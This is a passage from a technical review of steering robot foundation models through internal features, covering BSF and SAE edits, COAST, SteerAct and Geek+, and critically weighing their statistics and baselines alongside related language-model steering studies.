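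Swann's team expects steering to be harder on physical robots because few general-purpose policies succeed reliably on them. A failed rollout is difficult to interpret, since the policy might have failed without steering too. Buurmeijer's tasks avoided this problem because π0.5 could already grasp all the objects.

### Redirecting a robot to another object

In October 2026, *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* tested whether editing a few features could make MolmoAct2 reach for an object other than the one named in its instruction. The researchers compared BSFs with ordinary SAEs.

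#### Three places to intervene

In the open-loop tests, two objects sat at opposite ends of a table, so the first predicted action chunk revealed which one the robot was aiming for. The team used 13 pairs of objects to create 52 combinations of scene and instruction. They edited the model in three places:

- At layer 3, they edited the token for the object's name, to change what the robot was looking for.
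- At layer 7, they edited 63 image tokens that covered the area with the objects, to change where the robot perceived each one.
- At layer 23, they edited the token from which the model reads out its action, to change where the arm should go.

They measured each edit against activation patching, which replaces the whole activation with one from a run that targets the other object. If patching moves the predicted endpoint by the vector p and the feature edit moves it by s, the recovery is

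R = 100 × (s · p) / ‖p‖²

Suppose patching moves the endpoint 20 cm to the left, and the feature edit moves it 15 cm to the left and 5 cm forward. The recovery is 75%, because only movement in the same direction as patching counts.

The table shows average results on inputs that the team had not used to choose the features.

| Edited tokens | BSF features | BSF recovery | SAE features | SAE recovery |
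|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action readout | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

BSFs needed fewer features than the SAE, but each BSF feature contains three numbers. As a result, the average BSF edit to the image tokens changed about 61 numbers per token, compared with 36 for the SAE, and it still recovered less of the effect. The advantage of BSFs in these tests is that an engineer has fewer features to find and interpret.

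The Fisher-weighted BSF recovered more than the ordinary BSF on image tokens (88.3%) but less on the other two (78.9% and 83.9%). For the object's name, it found no working set of features in 2 of the 52 cases.

The team tested each type of edit on a different kind of input not used to choose the features. It tested edits to the name with the two objects' positions swapped, edits to the image with the other object's instruction, and edits to the action readout with new pairs of objects. The near-perfect recovery at the action readout is the most impressive of the three results, because a direction chosen with some objects also worked for others.

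#### Sixty complete attempts

The team then tested the edits to the object's name in closed loop. They told the robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and used the edit to steer it toward another object. They ran 10 trials in each direction for each of three pairs of objects, or 60 trials per method, and moved the objects and the basket before every trial.

| Outcome | BSF | SAE |
|---|---|---|
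| Went for the other object | 60 of 60 (100%) | 53 of 60 (88.3%) |
| Grasped it | 58 of 60 (96.7%) | 50 of 60 (83.3%) |
| Put it in the basket | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 45 of 60 (75.0%) |

Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether these trials used a physical robot or a simulator. The paper describes other experiments as "real-world" or "real-robot", but not these. These trials are good evidence about closed-loop steering, but can't be counted as evidence about physical robots.

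The positions changed in every trial, so the edit must have carried information about the object itself rather than sending the arm to a fixed place. The edit also worked with an instruction that mentioned a basket, although the team had chosen the features using the shorter instruction "pick up the" followed by the object's name.

The difference in completed tasks between the methods is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01), but much of it comes from one case. When redirected from a towel to a computer mouse, the robot completed only 4 of 10 trials with the SAE edit, compared with 8 with the BSF edit. In the other five cases combined, it completed 41 of 50 with the SAE and 48 of 50 with the BSF, a difference of borderline significance (p is about 0.05). An SAE trained from a different random starting point might also have found better or worse features for the towel and the mouse.

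#### Why this is not yet a test of unpromptable behaviour

The edit switches a robot from one object to another by replacing part of the original noun's representation with the corresponding part from the other noun. The team did not compare this with asking for the other object, so the result does not show that a prompt would fail. The patching experiments suggest that asking would have worked, since the other noun's activations redirected the model.

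The trials show that a small edit can persist through a whole task without stopping the robot from finishing it. That is useful if, for instance, an engineer wants to prevent a robot from acting on one word in a user's request. The paper does not report how often the unsteered policy completed these tasks, so we can't tell how much the edits reduced its reliability.

The team did not test the other two kinds of edit in closed loop. An edit to fixed image tokens stops matching the objects once the arm moves them or blocks the camera's view, and a fixed change to the target position becomes wrong as the arm gets closer. According to the paper, both edits would need to adapt as the robot moves. These edits could also more plausibly do something words cannot, because there is no obvious way to change where the model perceives an object by giving it an instruction.

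#### A physical test without steering

The same paper tested a feature's link to behaviour on real robots, but by changing the training data rather than the activations. The team found moments in DROID when a π0.5 feature for recovering from failed grasps was active, and left them out of the training loss, which removed 1.38% of the action tokens. They then closed the robot's gripper by hand before it could grasp an object, and timed how long the robot took to reopen it.

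In the paper's table, the average time rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials. In its text, the average rose from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the delay is large in both versions. Leaving out randomly chosen moments instead gave an average of 4.34 seconds in the table. The feature therefore identified training data that mattered for this behaviour, but the experiment does not show that amplifying the feature would make a robot recover sooner.

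### What the trials leave untested

The UR5 and DROID experiments both used a single arm with a two-finger gripper. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* lists mobile robots and two-armed robots as important next tests. A probe might not transfer even to another arm of the same type if the cameras are in different places, because it learns from activations that depend on the camera images. Buurmeijer's team does not report trying the mug probe on a different mug or in another room, so we don't know whether each new mug or room would require 50 new labelled rollouts.

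The tasks were also short. In a longer task, a robot might have to make the right choice several times. A robot that takes a mug by the handle 74% of the time would do so with four mugs in a row only about 30% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. An edit that stays on for the whole task could also interfere with later steps, such as placing the mug in a rack where the handle gets in the way.

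The mug test recorded which part of the mug the robot grasped but not whether it spilled coffee, which could happen even with the right grasp. Neither study measured grip force, and Buurmeijer's team tested limits on lift height only in simulation.

None of these experiments tested steering with people nearby. A hand reaching across the table would change the camera images, possibly in ways absent from the probe's training data, and the edit could then push the robot too hard or in the wrong direction. Slowing down near a person would be one of the most valuable uses of steering, but in the UR5 speed test, a steered model never controlled the arm.

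## Can steering correct failures that no instruction fixes?

Steering has made robot policies succeed more often at tasks they could already do some of the time, both in simulation and on physical robots. The most thoroughly documented study did not compare steering with prompting, so it is mostly unknown whether a better instruction would have done the same.

### Why telling a robot to succeed rarely helps

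Instructions probably fail here because the training labels are too coarse, as with lift height. Most recordings show people completing the task, so the labels never linked a word such as "successfully" to a particular kind of movement. When the policy fails, its predicted movement is slightly wrong for the scene, and a command to succeed contains no information about the error.

A correction such as "grasp slightly deeper" does contain that information, but it helps only if training linked those words to that movement. Chen and colleagues' motion commands created such a link for words such as "left".

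Adding language to the training data may still not be enough. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a training recipe for robot models, examined models trained to write out their reasoning or name the current subtask. The action expert attended mostly to the images and very little to this text, so a model can learn to describe the right movement while predicting its movements from vision alone. When the training text linked the current situation to an intended effect and then to an action, the expert attended to the text much more. Attention is only indirect evidence of what a model uses, but the result suggests that some of these failures come from how the text is written.

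### How COAST works

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) run a policy 15 times on a task and record the activations at one layer, usually in the action expert. In π0.5, they average these activations over the action tokens, which gives one vector of 1,024 numbers for each denoising step. They then sort the vectors by whether the run succeeded.

For each group, they compute a conceptor, a matrix that keeps directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others:

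C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the covariance matrix of the group's activations, I is the identity matrix, and α, called the aperture, sets how much variance a direction needs to pass through. A direction with variance λ gets the weight

μ = λ / (λ + α⁻²)

If α is 1, a variance of 9 gives a weight of 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1.

The next step looks for directions that vary in the successes and not in the failures. Conceptors have their own versions of NOT and AND:

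¬C = I − C

A ∧ B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The steering matrix is C(steer) = C(success) ∧ ¬C(failure). While the robot runs, the method replaces each activation h, written as a column, with

h′ = [(1 − β)I + βC(steer)] h

where β sets the strength. The best settings in the search mostly had β at 0.1 or 0.3. The table works through four directions with β = 0.1, assuming that both conceptors have the same axes.

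| Direction varies in | Success weight | Failure weight | Combined weight | Activation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| successes only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| failures only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

So the gate shrinks every direction, but those specific to success the least. The edit is mild, which probably matters in π0.5's action expert, where Jin and colleagues found that removing a single top-ranked feature usually ruins the task.

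COAST also ignores the difference between the two groups' average activations, which ordinary steering relies on. It subtracts each group's own average, then measures how much the activations vary within that group. Miao and colleagues argue that this variance reflects what matters for the task. One possible reason is that a successful rollout passes through approaching, grasping and placing, while a failed one may get stuck in a single phase.

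The team tested three versions. The global version uses one gate throughout, the per-step version fits a separate gate for each denoising step, and the positive-only version leaves out the failures.

### Results in simulation

The main tests used MetaWorld, RoboCasa (a simulator that changes the kitchen, objects and lighting in every episode) and the ten long tasks in LIBERO. They included three VLAs and Diffusion Policy, a robot model that is not a VLA. The table gives the average success rate without steering, then the change in percentage points with each method. The COAST column shows results for the global version.

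| Model and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Difference of averages | SAE features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 69% | −16 | +10 | +8 | +25 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (10 tasks) | 71% | +5 | 0 | +8 | +11 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | −3 | +4 | +17 | +33 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 62% | −3 | +10 | +15 | +23 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | −9 | +2 | +9 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | −9 | +3 | +10 | +16 |
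| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | – | +4 | +10 | +13 |

Gains on some tasks were much larger. In LIBERO, π0.5 put two mugs on the correct plates in 7% of rollouts without steering and 60% with it. In MetaWorld, its success rate at moving an object over a wall rose from 20% to 87% with the global gate and to 100% with the per-step gate.

Fully trained VLAs rarely fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so the team used partly trained models there. The LIBERO version of π0.5 had completed 2,000 of 30,000 training steps, and the MetaWorld version 5,000 of 30,000. In practice, an engineer would finish the training. The RoboCasa results are more relevant to a deployed robot because those models were fully trained and still failed often. Steering improved their results by 13 to 16 points.

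Removing the failure directions also mattered less on RoboCasa than on LIBERO. With π0.5, the positive-only version averaged 56% on RoboCasa, compared with 55% for both versions that used failures. On LIBERO, it averaged 63%, compared with 76% and 80%.

#### How much of the gain comes from choosing the best setting?

According to the paper, the team chose the settings on the 15 original rollouts and measured success on 30 new ones. The reported numbers don't fit this description. All 30 steered success rates listed for π0.5 on LIBERO are multiples of 1/15. With 30 rollouts each, about half should fall between those multiples, at values such as 50% or 57%. The unsteered rates also exactly match the success counts in the 15 original rollouts. For π0-FAST on MetaWorld, the paper reports 16 rollouts per condition.

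According to their captions, the MetaWorld tables also report the best success rate over a sweep of settings. If the team chose the best setting on the same rollouts it reported, the gains are overstated. For example, if a policy succeeds half the time and steering does nothing, the best of nine settings, each tested independently in 15 rollouts, would still show an average success rate of about 69%.

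In a control, the team replaced the gate's directions with random ones, kept its weights, and again reported the best setting. Over the 26 MetaWorld tasks that π0.5 sometimes failed, average success was 58% without steering, 55% with the random gate, 68% with a difference of averages and 80% with COAST. In GR00T on RoboCasa, the random gate lowered success by 2 points. If the searches for the best setting were similar in size, selection alone can't explain COAST's advantage.

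Results on individual tasks are harder to interpret. For the ten MetaWorld tasks that the paper lists separately in this comparison, the random gate raised the average from 36% to 61%, and COAST raised it to 79%. More than half of the improvement on these tasks may not come from the directions COAST found. Most of the tasks had low unsteered scores, and some of those scores were probably low by chance.

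#### Using one task's gate on another

Miao and colleagues also report that a gate fitted to one task can help with another if the two tasks fail in similar ways. An engineer could then correct a new task without collecting rollouts for it. But the results table can't be correct as labelled. It gives a gain of 80 percentage points on a LIBERO task that already succeeded 60% of the time, and several other entries would also put success above 100%. Until the team corrects the table, it's unclear how well the gates transfer.

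### COAST on a physical arm

The hardware tests used π0.5 on a DROID arm, without fine-tuning for the tasks. The robot had to open a drawer fully, close a microwave until it latched, and put a toy duck in a cabinet, with 15 trials per task. Steering raised average success by about 40 percentage points, with the largest gain on the drawer. If the unsteered policy also had 45 total trials, the standard error of this difference is at most about 10.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

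For the microwave task, the team had only one successful rollout to fit the gate to, and the steered robot then succeeded in 46% of trials. The 95% interval for 7 successes in 15 trials is about 25% to 70%. The result is encouraging, but fitting the gate to one success broke the team's own rule of using at least three successes and three failures.

The main hardware comparison was with unsteered policies, including π0-FAST and GR00T. Comparisons with a random gate and a few prompts, such as telling the robot to pull the drawer handle further, would also have been useful.

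Steering with COAST also slowed π0.5 in a separate timing test, from 127 to 158 milliseconds per run. Adding a single vector instead took about as long, so the delay comes mainly from intercepting the activations.

### Does COAST use a skill the policy already has?

The conference abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* attributes the failures of current VLAs to an inability to retrieve relevant knowledge while generating actions. The results fit that explanation for tasks the policy sometimes completes. A policy that succeeds in one rollout out of 15 can already produce the necessary movements, so steering may only have to make them more frequent.

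Tasks that the policy never completed in unsteered rollouts are a better test of whether steering can add a skill. The team tried four of these with π0-FAST, using only the failures to build the gate. The best settings succeeded in 38%, 12%, 6% and 0% of rollouts. Each task had 16 rollouts, so 6% is a single success. A policy with a true success rate of up to about 19% could also plausibly fail all 16 unsteered rollouts, so π0-FAST may already have had some ability at all four tasks. Only the 38% result, on turning a dial, is clearly more than noise, and even that was the best of several settings.

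The distinction between retrieving a skill and learning one is not entirely sharp. COAST is "training-free" in that it needs no gradient descent, but its gate for π0.5 is a matrix of about a million numbers fitted to rollouts of one task. Multiplying a layer's output by this matrix is equivalent to inserting an extra linear layer into the network, so the gate can contain some task-specific information that the original policy lacked.

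#### The comparison with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on so little data lowered average success in five of the six comparisons, which the team attributes to overfitting. This baseline used LoRA for 200 steps on the policy's own successful rollouts. The main text gives the number of rollouts as 15, the same as for COAST, but the appendix gives it as 30.

This comparison favours COAST in two ways. First, fine-tuning learned only from successes, while COAST also used the failures, so fine-tuning had very little to train on for a task with one success in 15. Second, the team searched for good steering settings for each task but used the same fine-tuning settings for all of them. Fewer training steps, or mixing the new rollouts with the original training data, might at least have prevented the losses.

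So COAST is a reasonable choice when an engineer has about a dozen rollouts and no demonstrations. Fine-tuning might well do better with a few dozen good demonstrations, but the study doesn't test how many it would need to outperform COAST.

### Steering only when the robot seems to be failing

COAST applies its gate throughout the rollout, even when nothing is going wrong. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single SAE feature and determines at each step whether to push it, in which direction and how hard. It needs 24 rollouts per task, labelled as successes or failures, and an SAE already trained on the policy's activations, which all tasks share.

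The method summarises how a feature's activation rises and falls over a rollout in a list of 18 numbers. It takes the feature's values at three successive decisions and records only their order, so the values 2, 5 and 3 give the same pattern (low, high, middle) as 20, 50 and 30. It counts how often each of the six possible orders occurs, both for successive decisions and for every second decision, and adds a few summary statistics. Because the list contains frequencies, the method can compare rollouts that progress at different speeds.

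To choose a feature, the team computes

score = 2D(success, failure) − D(success, success) − D(failure, failure)

where D is the average distance between the lists of rollouts in the two groups. The highest-scoring feature is the one whose patterns differ most between successes and failures, relative to the differences within each group.

During a new rollout, the method goes through three steps at each decision:

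1. It checks whether the rollout so far has produced enough patterns for a reliable comparison.
2. It checks whether these patterns are closer to the failures than to the successes. If either check fails, it leaves the policy alone. To avoid switching on and off too quickly, it waits for several consecutive results before changing state.
3. It tries a range of positive and negative strengths, predicts how each would change the feature's latest value, and picks the one that makes the pattern look most like a success.

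The edit is then the usual x′ = x + αd, with a new α at each decision. The predicted change is proportional to the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the feature is inactive on every token, the predicted change is zero for any α, so this method isn't designed to switch it on.

Its third step has the same weakness as Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller, since making an internal reading look right doesn't guarantee the right movement. If a feature flickers because the gripper has slipped, smoothing out the flicker would not restore the grip, so only the robot's success rate can show whether the step works.

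Zhou and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10%, so a policy that succeeded half the time would succeed about 55% of the time. They tested π0.5 and Fast-WAM, a model that also represents how the world will change, on nine tasks from each of two simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0 and DexJoCo. They also ran trials on a real robot, including one where it pushed a cube over a line with a shovel.

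An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 55% in a single task would require about 1,600 rollouts with steering and 1,600 without. But π0.5 improved on all 18 simulated tasks, which would happen only about once in 262,000 times if each task were equally likely to get better or worse. The effect therefore seems small but consistent, provided the team didn't choose the tasks after seeing the results.

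SteerAct probably draws on existing skills too, since its target patterns come from the policy's own successful rollouts. The five questions that structure its experiments include how much data the method needs, but not how it compares with fine-tuning on the same 24 rollouts, which is an important comparison for a gain of this size.

### Geek+ and the sideways bread

The largest reported improvement comes from Geek+, a Chinese warehouse robotics company. 新智元's *一块面包，就让全球机器人集体破防？* (2026), a news article based largely on the company's account, describes a robot that had learned to pick up bread that stood upright. When the bread lay on its side, the robot still recognised it and tried to grasp it, but usually missed by a small distance and succeeded in 5% of attempts.

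Geek+ let an operator correct this in ordinary language, for instance by telling the robot to go deeper when grasping the bread. A separate vision-language model looks up the correction in a table of internal features, so the policy itself doesn't have to process the sentence. The system then amplifies or suppresses the matching feature, up to a fixed limit.

To build the table, the company trained SAEs on the policy's activations and tested how each feature changed the robot's movements. It kept features whose effect had a consistent direction, grew steadily with the strength of the edit and was mostly limited to one kind of movement (a feature for depth, for example, should not also twist the wrist). Most of the features that passed were in the action expert.

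With these corrections, success with the sideways bread rose from 5% to 95%. Across all the real-robot tests outside the training distribution, the overall success rate rose from 17.5% to 87.5%. The policy's weights stayed the same, and Geek+ collected no new demonstrations.

The article doesn't give the number of trials, and no technical paper about them seems to be public. The percentages would fit 20 trials with the bread and 20 of another task in each condition, for totals of 7 successes out of 40 without steering and 35 out of 40 with it. If that guess is right, the 95% interval for the steered success rate is about 74% to 95%, and the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

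The missing baselines are a bigger problem. The article argues that broad instructions don't give stable control over details such as depth, but it reports no trials in which the operator's correction went straight to the policy. If the gripper always stops slightly short, a much simpler fix would be to add a fixed offset to its commanded position. Internal steering would have to beat that offset to justify the extra work, perhaps by adapting when the bread's angle or height changes.

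Part of the improvement also comes from the operator, who saw what had gone wrong and described the remedy. COAST and SteerAct instead derive a correction from labelled rollouts.

新智元 says the system can correct skills the robot already has but can't teach it new ones. The bread result supports the first claim, since the robot could already pick up an upright loaf. The article compares the method with fine-tuning only on time and cost. Fine-tuning on a few dozen demonstrations with sideways bread might have worked just as well, and the robot would then no longer need an operator's correction.

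### Finding the training data behind a skill

Engineers can also use a feature to change what a policy learns. In the failure-recovery experiment from *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, masking a small share of training tokens, selected using a BSF feature, made the robot much slower to reopen a closed gripper.

This experiment removed a skill rather than repairing a failure, but it suggests where the skill came from. The retrained policy still had its general pretraining and nearly all of the robot data, but it recovered much more slowly without the small part that was removed. For at least this behaviour, the policy seems to depend on training examples of robots recovering, and a policy trained without any may have little recovery skill for steering to draw out.

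An engineer could test this by amplifying the recovery feature in the retrained policy. If the gripper reopened promptly, the policy would still have the skill, and masking would only have made it harder to trigger. If nothing changed, the policy would probably need the missing data.

The same feature could help supply that data. An engineer could use it to find recoveries in a large collection of recordings and give them more weight during fine-tuning, or to see which kinds of recovery are rare and record more of them. This takes longer than steering, but it could teach a policy something it doesn't yet know, and the robot would need no edit while it runs. The paper tested only the removal, so it is unknown whether giving these moments more weight would make a robot recover faster.

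## Why do interventions fail or disturb other behaviour?

Some edits fail because the chosen feature has little influence on the behaviour, and others because they are applied at the wrong place in the model or at the wrong strength. An edit that works can still damage unrelated abilities. Occasionally, a model returns to its original task while the steering continues.

### A clear feature may control very little

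Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. This shows what the feature detects, but not how it affects later layers. Swann and colleagues could interpret most of the features they sampled from robot models, but they note as a limitation that many clean features had weak or unpredictable effects in steering. They suggest this is because a feature can predict an event without helping to cause it, and because the flow-matching steps that turn activations into movement may distort the effect of an edit.

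The largest test of this gap comes from language models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To score steering, the team amplified 100 features from each SAE and graded the answers with the AxBench method. They then compared the SAEs two at a time and computed Kendall's coefficient, which without ties is

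τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable SAE in a pair was therefore also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared at the two densest settings.

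The labels may partly explain even this weak link. Each feature's steering target was its own description. If that description is wrong, the feature will score badly on both measures, which makes them agree whether or not interpretable features steer better. The comparison is also between whole SAEs, so an engineer can't use it to decide how much weight to give to the clarity of a particular feature.

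Wang and colleagues suggest choosing features by their effect on the output instead. They amplify each feature and measure how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes. Features that cause a large change in either direction become candidates for steering. These features had steering scores 53% higher on average than features chosen with the best earlier output-based method, and among them the link between interpretability and steering score fell to about zero. An engineer therefore does better to test a feature's effect on the output before trying to interpret it.

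#### Features whose effect depends on the context

A feature can also strongly affect the output without pushing it in a fixed direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. The changes rarely pointed the same way in any of the three SAE designs tested, so the features mostly did not work like simple steering directions.

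The team distinguishes features tied to a piece of information, such as the country a city is in, from features tied to an operation. In one task, the model sees a random sequence of words, sees it again later, and has to output the word that came next the first time. A feature that supports this copying raises the score of "enlarged" in one prompt and of a different word in the next, so its effects scatter across the vocabulary. The effects of the factual features had more structure but usually still covered several directions.

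An operation feature can still be useful for control. Removing a copying feature might reliably stop the model from copying, even though token scores change differently each time. Whether the feature counts as controllable then depends on what the researcher measures. The dispute over where to steer a robot involves the same problem.

### Does control of movement sit in the action expert?

新智元 reports that Geek+, the warehouse robotics company that corrected its robot's grasp on sideways bread, found that features in a VLA's language layers often had names that suggested movement, but changing them did not affect how the arm moved. Features that controlled the gripper and the position of the hand were mostly in the action expert, the other part of the VLA.

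The company runs five tests on each feature in a fixed order. They check whether the feature is faithful to the model's activations, whether it corresponds to movement, whether that correspondence generalizes, whether changing the feature changes the action, and whether the change is safe in closed loop. Language-layer features usually failed the second or third test, and only action-expert features passed all five.

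However, three other groups steered robots through the backbone. Swann's team made π0.5 hover over objects or skip a grasp, the BSF study redirected MolmoAct2 to other objects, and Buurmeijer's team changed π0.5's lift height and its grasp on a mug. Buurmeijer's team used probes that read only the backbone, not the action expert. The choice of model can't explain the conflicting results, because Geek+, Swann's team and Buurmeijer's team all worked with π0.5.

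#### The kind of edit

Jin and colleagues also found the backbone unresponsive. Their results are almost directly comparable with Swann's because both teams edited layer 5 of π0.5's backbone on LIBERO tasks. Jin's team removed single top-ranked features, and the success rate stayed between 95.8% and 96.7%, compared with 96.8% without an edit. Swann's team instead added a single feature's direction, and the robot stopped completing its task.

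The two edits differ greatly in size. Removing a feature takes away only what is there, and other features may serve the same function. Swann's team added the direction to every token at a strength they chose. With about 800 tokens, the combined push is about 28 times as long as the same push on one token, since √800 is about 28. The results are therefore compatible, with the backbone tolerating the loss of one feature but not a strong push along one.

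#### The measure

Geek+ keeps only features that move the arm in a consistent direction. This is sensible for a feature like "grasp deeper", but it would exclude a feature that selects an object. If a banana is on the left in one scene and on the right in the next, an edit that selects the banana sends the arm left and then right. The edit makes the robot reach for the banana both times, but the feature would be excluded because the two movements have no consistent direction.

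*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* shows that such features exist. In its trials, the BSF edit to the noun redirected the robot every time, even though the objects moved between attempts. An edit like this would probably fail Geek+'s second test. If the company ran the causal test only on features that had passed the earlier tests, it may never have measured what many backbone features do.

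#### The token position

The right token to edit probably also depends on the layer. The same study redirected MolmoAct2 by editing the object's name in an early layer, image tokens in a later one and the action readout near the end. If information about the target moves through the network this way, editing the object's name at a late layer could easily have no effect. A team that finds no effect at one layer needs to check that it edited the tokens carrying the information there.

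In π0.5, the search is harder because image tokens can attend to everything else in the input. For example, one BSF feature that tracks the position of the robot's hand is active mostly on unused image positions near the robot's base, an unlikely place to start looking.

#### What is left of the disagreement

Most of the results fit a division in which the backbone controls what the robot does and the action expert controls how it does it. Lift height is an exception, because Buurmeijer's team changed it through the backbone. Their direction came from a probe trained on measured heights, whereas Geek+ started with features that people could name. The backbone may well contain directions for movement that do not match any single nameable SAE feature.

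In Jin's hardware tests, one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot running a fine-tuned π0.5 had to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert moved the hand further from the chips named in the instruction, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. So action-expert features can affect which object the robot approaches, or at least how well it does so. But the suppression may only have degraded the movement, and the team did not reliably control which colour the robot approached.

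An edit can change the action a model names without changing the action it takes, even when the same network produces both. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) studied G0.5, a robot model that writes a plan before it acts and produces words and actions as tokens from a single backbone. Edits along directions linked to words changed which hand the plan named but redirected none of 35 reaches, though with so few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. The model combines attention, which looks up earlier tokens, with a recurrent memory, which carries a running summary forward. Inserting the memory from a prompt that named the other hand redirected 60% of the reaches, but only when the researchers also forced the plan and the arm tokens to that side.

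In that model, the words depended mainly on attention and the movements on the recurrent memory. Whether an edit works probably depends on whether it lies on the path that produces the movement, and "backbone" and "action expert" are only rough names for parts of that path. An experiment that applied edits of the same size at both sites, and recorded both the choice of object and the hand's trajectory, would answer most of the remaining questions.

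Differences between architectures are a less likely explanation for these failures than they first seemed. The conference abstract by Buurmeijer and colleagues says action-relevant features are hard to separate in OpenVLA and easy to recover in π0.5. But their full paper finds that linear probes work in both kinds of model, and that the gap between simulated and real data is larger than any gap between architectures.

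### Crowded features and the search for a strength

An intervention on the right feature in the right place can still fail if its strength is wrong. It has no effect if it is too weak and breaks the model if it is too strong, and the range in between varies from feature to feature.

The geometry of the dictionary predicts some of this variation. Feature directions overlap, so steering along one also raises the activations of its close neighbours. If those neighbours promote the same behaviour, weaker steering is enough.

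In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested this with features related to refusing harmful requests. For each feature, they tried steering strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They compared that strength with the feature's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours, which anyone can compute from the SAE's weights without running the model.

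Crowded features needed less steering strength. At layer 20, the rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama 3.1 8B it was about −0.2, and in Qwen3-8B crowding predicted only whether a feature would work at all. The link weakened or vanished at the deepest layer tested in each Gemma model. At layer 36 of the 9B model, 46 of 100 features never reached the threshold.

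These correlations can help an engineer decide which features to try first, but not how strongly to steer them. When the team tried to predict the steering strength, the geometry explained almost none of the variation, a result they attribute partly to the coarse grid of strengths.

Steering a feature can have side effects even when it requires little strength. Crowded features require less strength because steering them also moves their neighbours, and some of those neighbours may do things the engineer doesn't want. *Look Before You Steer* leaves side effects to later work. Every feature in the study was selected for its link to refusal, so helpful neighbours were probably more common than they would be around a feature chosen for another purpose.

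#### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Another approach is to start steering and check early whether it's going well. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small language models, covering 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths. A language model sorted the answers into those that lacked the concept, those that included it and were coherent, and those that no longer made sense.

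As the steering strength rose, the share of successful answers rose and then fell. The range of strengths that worked varied a lot between concepts, and for some, a small increase took answers from lacking the concept to being nonsense. Averaged over all strengths, only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and method. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters did worst, at 7% to 15%. Suitable strengths also differed between models. Probe directions in Llama needed less than one-twentieth of the strength they needed in the other two models.

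The team lets the steered model write a few tokens, then runs the unsteered model on the same tokens, so any difference in the activations must come from the edit. A classifier uses these differences, at up to six tokens and several layers, to predict which of the three groups the finished answer will fall into.

For difference-of-averages vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 score was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. This score combines precision and recall and weights the three outcomes equally, so always guessing the same outcome would score at most 0.33. Fan and colleagues used the classifier to search for a good steering strength and came close to the best possible results while generating far less text.

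The method needs a large number of labelled outcomes, which take much longer to collect for robots than for text. At one minute each, 1.4 million rollouts would occupy one robot arm for 2.7 years. A useful predictor might need far fewer, but a robot's outcome also depends on camera images that don't exist yet when the edit begins.

### One direction, several effects

The usual steering formula assumes that pushing further along a direction strengthens the same effect, and that adding two directions produces both effects. Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both assumptions in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

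In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one steering vector and four strengths. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards a different task, such as writing with a negative sentiment. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered the model well towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task.

It isn't hard to see how a network could do this. Let s be the strength of the push, and suppose three neurons in a later layer combine into

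r(s) = ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This response is zero up to s = 1, rises to 1 at s = 2, returns to zero at s = 3 and stays there, so it is nonzero only for strengths between 1 and 3. Four such groups of neurons, each responding to a different band of strengths, could give one direction four different effects. A neuron with a high enough threshold also stays off for either of two pushes alone and switches on only for their sum.

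Hewitt searched for vectors with these odd properties, so they may not resemble the directions researchers normally use. However, Hewitt disputes that SAE directions or differences of averages are any more natural, and points out that vectors learned by gradient descent often steer better. Researchers who want to rely on the distinction would need to define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

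That is a fair challenge, but the experiments show only that such vectors exist, not how common the behaviour is among ordinary steering vectors. Hewitt also acknowledges that additive steering and linear probes work well. The note distinguishes a strong claim, that all features are linear, from a weak one, that some are. The counterexamples show that we can't rely on linearity in general, but they don't refute the weak claim.

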